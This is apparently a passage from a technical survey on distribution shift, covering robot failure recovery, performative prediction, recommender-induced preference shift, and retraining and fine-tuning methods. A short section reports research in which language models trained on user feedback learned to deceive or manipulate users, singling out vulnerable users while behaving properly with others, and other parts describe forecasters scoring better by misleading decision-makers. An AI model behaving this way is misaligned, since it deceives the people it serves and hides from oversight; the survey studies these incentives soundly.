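A recovery controller may also interrupt attempts that would have succeeded. Let S and F be the shares of attempts that succeed and fail without recovery. If recovery turns a fraction c of the failures into successes and a fraction b of the successes into failures, the success rate changes by cF − bS. Recovery therefore helps only if b/c is less than F/S.

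On LIBERO-Object, a set of shorter tasks, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time, so its ratio of successes to failures (S/F) is 124. It fails 20 times in 2,500 attempts. If Backtrack spoiled 1% of the successes, it would add about 25 failures, more than the 20 it could rescue. For SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long, S/F is only 1.6, so rescuing 1.6% of the failures would make up for spoiling 1% of the successes.

False alarms make this worse for reliable policies. In a test on recorded attempts, the head for π0.5 flagged 80% of failing attempts and 2.0% of successful ones. If those rates held on LIBERO-Object, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every 16 correct ones. A false alarm does not always spoil the attempt. Backtrack gained π0.5 four successes in 2,500 attempts on LIBERO-Object, but the other two policies each lost five. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false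 alarms. On LIBERO-Long, one version with a lower threshold and longer retreats reduced π0.5's success rate by 1.92 points.

The timing of failure detection also matters. *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steers a frozen policy with goal images that the policy generated before starting the task. This raised success from 56.3% to 74.0% when the system was given the time of a failure the researchers had caused, but only to 64.4%, less than half the gain, when it had to detect the failure itself.

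*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts at each decision how far the task will have progressed if the policy continues, if the camera moves to a better view, or if the arm tries a new grasp. It then picks the best option, without using a failure detector. In simulated tasks with hidden or slipping objects, this raised the success rate from 13.3% to 30.0%, compared with 21.7% for the best fixed repair strategy. However, the system has to move its camera around before every decision, even when it then decides to continue.

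### Planning the return before moving

Backtrack moves the arm before anyone knows whether the policy can succeed from the new position. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CoRe, which plans the return before moving the arm. When the frozen policy's internal features look unusual, CoRe finds a recent moment from which the robot can continue without losing completed work. It then edits stored camera images to show what the robot would see if it carried on from there, and runs the policy on the edited images. This simulated run gives a target position for the arm. It stops just before the gripper would touch anything, because the method cannot predict the effects of contact.

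Before the robot moves, the system runs further simulations to find out which of the displaced objects it needs to put back. The robot then returns those objects to their places, moves the arm to the target position and gives control back to the policy.

On a real robot arm, Zhang and colleagues disturbed 100 attempts by knocking the arm, rearranging the objects or changing the instruction partway through. The policy alone completed 21 and CoRe completed 90. CoRe also reduced collisions and emergency stops from 21 to 5. Planning typically took 9.7 seconds, compared with 46.6 seconds to pick up and place one object. In some of the simulated tests, the simulator rather than the arm put the objects back, which inflates the results. In those tests, π0.5's success rate rose from 43.5% to 88.2%, or to 81.9% after the researchers accounted for grasps the arm would have missed.

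Most of the benefit seems to come from restoring the scene at all. In a simulated comparison, resetting everything to the start of the task gave 88.5% success, returning everything to the last suitable moment gave 89.6%, and CoRe gave 90.7%. CoRe's planning mainly reduced the number of objects moved, which averaged 0.67 per attempt, compared with 1.18 and 1.14 for the other two methods.

### Backing away and asking for help

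A mobile robot can often recover by going back the way it came. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) retrain a navigation policy so that its internal features also give a score for how unfamiliar an image is and show which part is unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar part is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise it replays its recent actions in reverse. If the view is still unfamiliar after a set number of tries, the robot stops and asks a person for help.

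The researchers tested InFeR on a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each type of failure. The robot correctly asked for help every time its cameras went black and in 95% of dead ends. It got out of 75% of the blocked spots that needed only a short detour, and dealt with 85% of obstacles that suddenly appeared close by. A version that chose its recovery moves at random succeeded 55% of the time in each of the last two situations. The robot using InFeR also completed a 300-metre route through a building and a park without human help, recovering from three failures on the way.

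### Shifts a robot cannot undo

Gao and colleagues reason that the camera image depends on the physical state of the scene, so restoring the state also restores the image. This holds only if the camera stays the same. If someone knocks a fixed camera askew, the image will still be unfamiliar even after the arm returns to exactly where it was. Unless the robot can straighten the camera, somebody has to realign it, retrain the policy or convert the new view into the old one.

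Returning to a familiar state may not help when the task changes, because the robot may already be in one. CoRe can handle a new instruction partway through a task, but in those experiments the policy had already learned every skill it needed. Returning to an earlier state cannot give the policy a skill it never learned. Under concept shift, where the same scene and instruction now require a different action, a density estimate based on positions will not trigger the recovery policy.

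Some physical changes, such as a broken cup, are also irreversible. Shin and colleagues' tests excluded physical damage and objects that had left the workspace, and Landeg and Tambe note that Backtrack cannot help once a failure has made the task impossible.

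## Systems that gain from keeping their environment predictable

Engineers design recovery policies to return a robot to familiar states. Training can also produce such behaviour unintentionally, if engineers reward a system for accuracy and its outputs affect what it has to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The score rises if the predictions improve, but also if the recommendations make users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call any shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift".

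A shift that the system itself causes is not always harmful. A collision warning, for example, is meant to make collisions rarer. The danger is that a high accuracy score does not show whether the model has learned to predict its environment or has made the environment easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls these "learning" and "steering". Steering can also go further than restoring the environment, because it may make the world more predictable than it originally was.

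### Why exaggeration can pay

A prediction is "performative" if it influences its own outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ, the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely.

A forecast of 75% is the only one that matches the probability it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the true probability to only 76.7%, so it is off by almost seven percentage points. Its expected squared error is still lower, at 0.1833, because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

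The problem extends beyond squared error to all "strictly proper" scoring rules, under which an honest forecast uniquely earns the best expected score as long as it can't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every such rule there are cases where a forecast's influence on the outcome lets a dishonest forecast score better, even though exactly one honest forecast exists. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%.

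### When repeated retraining settles

Influence also causes trouble when nothing in training rewards steering. If deploying a model changes the data, the next model learns from the changed data, and deploying that one changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining then chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ),

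where ℓ is the loss, a measure of error on one data point. They prove that this process converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's simplified statement, the three quantities are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. Changing the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd, where the distance between distributions is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other.
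- β, the smoothness of the loss. Moving a data point by d changes the slope of the loss, with respect to the parameters, by at most βd.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. As the parameters vary, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2.

Each round leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to the stable point.

Suppose a navigation app forecasts that a journey will take θ minutes. Drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long, so the journey actually takes 40 − ε(θ − 40) minutes. With a loss of half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. Retraining sets each forecast equal to the last observed journey time.

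| Sensitivity ε | 1st forecast | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 36 | 42 | 39 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 28 | 58 | 13 |

With ε = 0.5, the error halves each time and the forecasts approach 40. With ε = 1.5, the drivers overreact and each forecast is further from 40 than the last.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's three assumptions fails, and the losses of large neural networks are generally not strongly convex in their parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes this requirement by measuring sensitivity to the predictions instead of the parameters. Outside causes can also move the stable point, as when roadworks change the normal journey time. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that real shifts seldom come from the model alone, and adds an outside source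 of change whose weight can vary over time.

### Why a stable point can be a bad one

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data it would itself produce. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case where retraining converges to the worst available model. To put their formula in commercial terms, suppose a company spends θ²/2 on advertising and earns θz, where z is customers' interest. That interest depends on the advertising, with z = 0.75θ.

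An analyst who treats the current interest as fixed will set θ equal to z. Starting from θ = 1, repeated retraining lowers θ to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and eventually to zero. The process converges because ε is 0.75 and β and γ are 1. But the company's real profit is 0.75θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.25θ², so zero advertising is the least profitable level. The analyst misses this by not considering that more advertising would create more interest.

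There can also be several stable points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. With their formula for the readers' response, the actual probability of a run matches the forecast at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper repeatedly updates its forecast to the probability that the last one produced, it ends at 10% when it starts at 50%, and at 90% when it starts at 70%. Although the bank's customers would prefer the 10% end point, the usual accuracy scores rate the two equally because the outcome is equally predictable at both.

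### Training methods that reveal the incentive

A system that could gain by steering its environment will not necessarily learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and they built very simple tests to see which training methods lead the learner to act on it.

In one test, a model predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best immediate prediction for each, but predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error but removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which reduces the current error, almost never exploited this effect.

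The result changed when the researchers added meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm adjusts the learning process. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the models often sacrificed current accuracy to make the next step easier. Gradient descent still did not account for later steps, but the outer algorithm copied high-scoring learners, including those that had made their own task easier.

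The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, which should lead it to defect. It defected under the basic algorithm but often cooperated under population-based training.

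Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Even without meta-learning, it led to mostly cooperative play in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a specially chosen starting point. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to receive the reward for earlier cooperation while cooperating again, and it credited that reward to the current move.

The researchers' remedy, "context swapping", rotates the learners through separate instances of the environment, so that if one learner makes an instance easier, the next learner there benefits. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen without meta-learning, although small populations with frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

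### Recommenders that shift preferences

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page increases a user's interest in similar ones, and users whose interests match the top article come back more often. The recommender learns to predict which article each user will click.

Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. It caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy exceeded 60%, and less below that level. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. The researchers think it is unsuitable because the copies drift apart, so the best recommendations differ between copies. Because the researchers programmed how the simulated users respond, the simulation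 shows that a training method can amplify a shift, but not that real users respond this way.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares recommenders with short and long horizons. The simulated users choose less randomly when they hold certain preferences, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users towards those preferences. The paper also tests a penalised objective that rewards items that would suit users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

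| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items under initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it shifted users towards a single set of preferences, and they then chose items they would not previously have valued. The penalty largely prevented this shift, but reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-horizon recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on the incentive, and they note that this would not happen in every real setting.

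### Language models and deployed systems

Language models trained on their users' approval face a similar incentive. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models by reinforcement learning on simulated feedback, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, which makes the problem harder to detect. The experiment shows that models can learn to find and exploit people who are easy to please, but not that they gradually make people easier to please. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that personalised models might do this through prolonged interaction, but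 does not test the claim.

Evidence from deployed systems is even weaker. Krueger and colleagues cite research on a real recommender whose range of recommended items narrowed over time. This could have happened because the system steered its users or because it learned what they already liked. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

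Separating a platform's influence on its users from its learning about them requires an intervention. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a platform's "performative power" as the largest average change it could cause in its users' data by changing its algorithm. They point to a randomised experiment on online search that used a browser extension. Such an experiment measures a platform's opportunity to steer its users rather than its incentive to do so, because a platform can have great influence that its training has not exploited.

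### Whether short horizons remove the incentive

An outer selection process can favor systems that change their future environment for long-term gain, even when each system is trained only on immediate results. Krueger and colleagues' meta-learning results show this, while their baseline results suggest that without such a process, a system trained this way has nothing to gain from changing the future. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the pressures that could have the same effect. For example, a company that keeps whichever recommender had the best figures last quarter is selecting for results over a whole quarter, even if the recommenders were trained on a much shorter horizon.

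Short horizons also don't remove the incentive for influence that benefits the system immediately. The coin forecaster gains from exaggerating on the same flip it predicts. And even without an incentive, a system can still influence its environment, as Carroll and colleagues' short-horizon recommender did.

### Objectives that give no credit for influence

Engineers can instead use an objective that ignores the benefits of steering. Ordinary retraining does this because it treats the latest data as given, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that in their setting its stable points are honest forecasts. But the bank example shows that an honest forecast can still lead to disaster.

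Sometimes no accurate forecast is possible because people act on the forecast and change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents the outbreak, and an outbreak always occurs without it, every published probability is wrong. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible if accuracy means that predictions are statistically indistinguishable from real outcomes, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

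The forecaster could instead give separate probabilities for an outbreak with distancing and without it. This removes the influence only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the officials' decision. If people also stay at home because they have read the forecast, the influence remains.

Conditional forecasts can also give a forecaster an incentive to mislead the decision-maker. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports honestly, the decision-maker picks the better action and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

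Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete, and to subtract the average score of the others from each one's score. A more predictable action then helps them all equally, so none of them gains by steering towards it. In a toy experiment, this could eliminate manipulation that the forecasters had already learned. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

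For recommenders, the corresponding idea is to serve people according to the preferences they would have had without the system. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a designer also has to know which changes in taste each user wants, because people welcome some of them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for AI systems that can change people's preferences. Each definition either risks allowing undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical.

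## Retraining and fine-tuning on new labelled data

Many shifts are not caused by the model, and many are permanent. Engineers usually respond by training on labelled examples from the new conditions. They then have to decide which data to use, whether to start from the old parameters, which parameters to change, and when to retrain.

### How much old data to use

With both old and new labelled data, an engineer can look for the parameters θ that minimise

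(1 − λ) × (average loss on new data) + λ × (average loss on old data).

The weight λ ranges from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which ignores the new data. Engineers often apply it by mixing old examples into the new training data, a method they call replay. In that case, λ is the share of old examples in the mix.

The best weight for the old data depends on the size of the shift and the number of new labels. Suppose a fault adds δ to every reading in the sorting machine, and the engineer has n newly labelled parts, half from each class. The model estimates the two class means and puts its cut midway between them. This cut is 0 on the old data, and on the new data it averages δ, the correct value, with variance 1/n. If the old cut gets weight λ and the new cut gets 1 − λ, the weighted cut's expected squared error is λ²δ² + (1 − λ)²/n, which is smallest when λ = 1/(1 + nδ²).

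With four new parts, the old data should get 74% of the weight after a drift of 0.3, but only 10% after a fault of 1.5. For the drift, the weight also falls to 10% once the engineer has 100 new parts. Old data are therefore most useful when the shift is small and new labels are scarce. They do harm if their labels are now wrong, for example because the factory has swapped the two classes.

Engineers mostly use replay to stop a model forgetting earlier tasks, but it can also improve performance on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained small language models on general web text and then on 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) of specialised text. Replaying web text in the second stage helped as much as having 1.87 times the specialised data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for computer code.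 With 8-billion-parameter models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. It helped less when the model had already seen some of the specialised data in the first stage. Replay also lengthens training by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the replayed share of the data, so a half-and-half mix takes twice as long.

Replay can hurt when a subject changes quickly. For *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 114 monthly collections of web pages in sequence. Using older pages for half of each month's training improved the models' predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995. But it worsened their predictions for PyTorch, a library from 2016, because many of the replayed pages predated PyTorch.

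Old examples also differ in how useful they are for retraining. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) sped up the retraining of an image classifier by rarely showing it the easiest and hardest tenths of the old images. The model had nothing left to learn from the easiest images and never learned the hardest. Balancing the numbers of old and new images made no difference. Keeping old data is usually affordable. Verwimp et al. estimate that the disks for one large image collection cost about a fiftieth as much as training a large model on it once.

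### Starting from scratch or from the old parameters

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) found that networks that continued training from their old parameters did worse on test examples than networks trained on the same data from a random start, even though both fitted the training data equally well. A possible explanation is that trained networks lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things quickly and accurately.

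Verwimp and colleagues found the same problem when they trained a small network on 70 classes of photographs and then added 30 more. Simply continuing was slower and less accurate than starting again. A remedy called "shrink and perturb" starts the new training from

θ_init = 0.4 θ_old + 0.001 θ_random,

which keeps a weakened version of what the network has learned and adds a little noise. This alone made continued training faster and more accurate than a fresh start. The researchers combined it with a penalty on moving far from the original random parameters, the selection of old images described above, and a shorter learning-rate schedule. The network then matched the fresh model's accuracy with 2.7 times less computation. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) also reports that shrink and perturb, or resetting the last layer, sometimes beat a fresh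 start on VGG-16, a larger network, whereas ordinary penalties on the parameters did not close the gap.

Large language models are so expensive to train that developers have a stronger reason to keep the old parameters. Pretraining needs no human labelling, because the model learns to predict the next token, which is already in the text. Continuing this training on new text is called continual pretraining, and the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes it as more practical than restarting when computation is limited.

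Starting from a model's old parameters can help even when the language changes. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 120 billion Portuguese tokens scored 11.7 on a Portuguese benchmark. A model of the same design that started from TinyLlama, which had learned mainly from English, scored 27.1. This comparison doesn't count the compute used to train TinyLlama, which is reasonable for a developer who can download it.

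Li and colleagues did count the compute used for the first training run. They compared updating one 3-billion-parameter model every month with training seven new ones from scratch, about one every two years. The last column of the table gives each method's average accuracy on 22 standard tasks. The other columns give its loss relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months, so lower is better.

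| Method | Training tokens | Loss on older months | Loss on current month | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, no replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 49.6 |
| Monthly updates, half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50.1 |
| The same, with a learning rate that falls over the years | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 49.3 |
| Seven models from scratch | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 50.6 |

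With replay and a falling learning rate, the updated model matched the fresh models on older pages and beat them on current ones, using 2.6 times less computation than all seven fresh models together. The fresh models remained better on the standard tasks and on NumPy. The saving depends on needing an up-to-date model throughout the period. Training only the last fresh model, which used 220 billion tokens, would have taken half the computation of the whole series of updates.

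Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued training six existing models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages newer than each model's original data. On questions about later news, scored from 0 to 1, five models improved and one got slightly worse. The average gain was 0.043 and the largest was 0.09. Each model's average accuracy on 13 other tasks changed by no more than 0.01. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens worked as well as a broader set of 40 billion.

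These conditions were favourable because 60–70% of the web addresses in the new data had already appeared in an earlier collection, so the new data provided replay automatically. A hospital that switches to a new scanner has no such overlap, so it has to add its old images to the training data deliberately.

### Which parameters to change

Engineers adapting a neural network to a small dataset have often changed only its last few layers, on the theory that the earlier ones have learned features that remain useful. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this practice in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained image classifiers on source data, then fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on a small labelled target set while freezing the rest.

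Their seven main tests covered three kinds of change:

- CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C corrupt the images, for example with noise.
- Living-17 and Entity-30 keep the classes but change their members, so that "vegetables" contains different vegetables.
- CIFAR-Flip reverses the numbering of the labels, while Waterbirds and CelebA remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and hair colour.

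| Dataset | Best part to tune | No fine-tuning | All layers | Best part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | First block | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 | A middle block | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | A middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
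| CelebA | Last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

Some of these gains are small, and the 0.4-point gain on Living-17 could be chance. Finding the best block to tune also took a separate training run for each block. An automatic rule that gives a higher learning rate to parameters with large gradients relative to their size needed only one run. It matched or beat tuning all layers on every dataset, but usually did worse than tuning the best single block.

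Which layer to retrain depends on what has changed, as a two-layer network illustrates. Its output is vᵀφ(Bx), where the matrix B is the first layer, the vector v is the last, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the inputs change from x to Ax, and A is invertible, replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores the old output exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. The new first layer translates the inputs back to their old form before applying B. If instead every correct answer is multiplied by t, replacing v with tv scales the output to match.

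Tuning the wrong layer may not work. If every entry of v is positive, the network's output can't be negative whatever the first-layer weights B are, so tuning the first layer can't reverse the sign of the answers.

Lee and colleagues prove that tuning both layers of a two-layer network sometimes does worse than tuning only the first, even though it can reach any solution that first-layer tuning can. In their example, the target inputs vary in a few directions that the source inputs did not. First-layer tuning learns the new directions from a few examples and leaves everything else intact. Full fine-tuning also changes the second layer, which then no longer fits the first in directions that the small sample misses. The proof depends on target data being scarce, and in the CIFAR-C experiments the advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as the amount of target data increased.

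### Selective tuning in larger models

Later work on robots supports the link between the kind of shift and the part to tune. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned each part of five vision-language-action models separately and measured how much its parameters changed. In all five models, changes in appearance altered the vision encoder's parameters most, and reworded instructions altered those of the language part most. New objects mainly affected the vision encoder and the part that produces movements.

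Real shifts often occur together, however, and tuning only one part of the model then works badly. The researchers tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices to add to them. When appearance, layout, objects and instructions all changed at once, the largest model succeeded 56.1% of the time with all the trainable parameters in the most affected part. Spreading the same number evenly across the parts gave 62.4%, allocating them according to each part's estimated need gave 73.4%, and full fine-tuning gave 74.6%.

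On a real robot arm, the divided budget and full fine-tuning did about equally well in most of the training scenes. In five scenes not used for training, the divided budget succeeded in 11 to 23 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 to 11 for full fine-tuning. Syed and colleagues trained every method for ten passes through the data, so full fine-tuning might have done better if they had stopped it earlier.

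The results for language models are less consistent. *LinguaMap* (2026) fits the pattern of 2022. It tuned models to answer in the right language, which is a change to the output, and tuning only the last layer of one model and the last two of another worked best. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning changes the top layers most in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it proposes tuning the middle ones. How far parameters move may therefore be a poor guide to where tuning is most useful.

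Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, choose which layers to fine-tune by how much each one changes the direction of the vectors passing through it. On four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, adding LoRA only to the layers that changed the direction most raised mathematics scores by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points compared with adding it to every layer. It also preserved more of the models' common-sense reasoning. Adding LoRA to the same number of randomly chosen layers gave worse results than adding it to the selected ones.

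### When to retrain

The simplest policy is a fixed schedule. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a week, each additional error costs $1, and retraining costs $2,000, including new labels. After each update, the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, so the additional errors cost $10 a week after one week, $20 after two, and so on. If c is the cost of retraining, k is the weekly increase in the cost of errors and τ is the number of weeks between updates, the average weekly cost is

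c/τ + kτ/2.

As the interval grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is smallest when they are equal, at τ = √(2c/k). Here that is √(4,000/10) = 20 weeks.

| Weeks between updates | Retraining, per week | Additional errors, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $400 | $25 | $425 |
| 10 | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 20 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 40 | $50 | $200 | $250 |

Because of the square root, drift that is four times as fast only halves the best interval. An interval half or twice the best length costs only 25% more, so a rough estimate of the drift is good enough. Errors that a freshly trained model makes don't affect the calculation, since retraining cannot remove them.

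A trigger based on measured error starts retraining when the error passes a threshold. In this example, a threshold two percentage points above the fresh model's error would also trigger an update every 20 weeks. Triggers are more useful when the drift is irregular, because a fixed schedule may leave a sudden fault uncorrected for months and then retrain when nothing has changed. In a synthetic test in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), retraining in response to error gave lower error than retraining at regular intervals with the same number of updates.

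Many triggers start retraining when the data change statistically, regardless of the cost. The CARA algorithm, from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023), weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of keeping an outdated model. UPF, the method in *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025), also forecasts the errors of both the current model and a newly trained one over the remaining periods, using a simple regression fitted to the past performance of earlier models. It accounts for uncertainty by comparing pessimistic estimates of the total cost.

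Regol and colleagues tested UPF on seven datasets, and it had the lowest cost among the practical methods on six. CARA did slightly better on the seventh, which covered flight delays. The next table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall. Retraining costs as much as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong in the "cheap" case and 90% in the "expensive" case.

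| Rule | Updates when cheap | Total cost | Updates when expensive | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift detector (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The shift detector does not account for cost, so it retrained equally often whether retraining was expensive or cheap. UPF came close to the best schedule when retraining was expensive, but updated less than half as often as it should have when retraining was cheap.

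The researchers also derive a quick test of whether to retrain at all. Let T be the number of periods ahead, α the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and L the most that one more period's data can change a model's error rate. The best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) updates. With eight periods, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, this limit is negative, so no retraining is worthwhile.

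### When labels arrive late

The new labels may describe conditions that have already passed. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of patients recovering from surgery. Doctors may need weeks of tests before they can label a case as a recovery or a complication, and by then new patients may show different patterns.

In the weekly example, if labels take d weeks to arrive, even a newly trained model is already d weeks out of date, and the average weekly cost becomes c/τ + k(d + τ/2). An eight-week delay adds $80 a week, which more frequent retraining cannot reduce, and the best interval is still 20 weeks. The delay also postpones any retraining triggered by measured error.

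Botos and colleagues measured how delayed labels affect accuracy on streams of images. At each step, the model classified a new batch and then received the labels for the batch from d steps earlier. When the task was to identify where photographs were taken, accuracy was 20.2% without delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. A delay of 10 steps caused about half of this loss. More training at each step recovered only part of the loss.

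Choosing old labelled examples that resembled the newest unlabelled images, and training on those instead of the latest labelled batch, worked better. With a delay of 10 steps, this recovered a third of the lost accuracy on the location task and all of it on a landmark recognition task. It recovered almost nothing on a collection of yearbook portraits, where hairstyles and clothing change over the decades. The method helps only if some old examples resemble the new conditions, and new fashions may not resemble any earlier ones.

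## What retraining can damage

Retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well, even when the new labels are correct and arrive on time. For example, retraining the sorting machine for the faulty sensor made it worse on readings from a healthy sensor, because a model with only one adjustable number cannot fit both conditions. A large network may have enough parameters to fit both, but ordinary training does nothing to protect its old abilities.

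### Forgetting

Training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the error on the current data. If all of that data is new, the updates don't account for errors on the old data and can overwrite parameters the old task depended on. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance on the old task catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which requires keeping old examples.

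A developer who cannot keep the old data, perhaps because they are medical records, can penalise changes to the parameters instead. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which slows learning most in the parameters that matter most to the old task. In the notation of *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), slightly simplified, training minimises

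L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

Here L_new is the loss on the new data, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old task depends on parameter i.

Suppose a model has two parameters, both 0 after the old training. The old task's loss is ½(9θ₁² + θ₂²), so it is nine times as sensitive to θ₁. The new task requires the parameters to add up to 2, and its loss is half the squared shortfall. Training on the new task alone moves both parameters to 1, which raises the old loss from 0 to 5. With a very light elastic penalty, θ₁ ends near 0.2 and θ₂ near 1.8. The model then does the new task almost perfectly, and the old loss rises only to 1.8. With the penalty's weight λ set to 1, the old loss rises only to 0.5, but the parameters add up to just 1.05, about halfway to the required sum.

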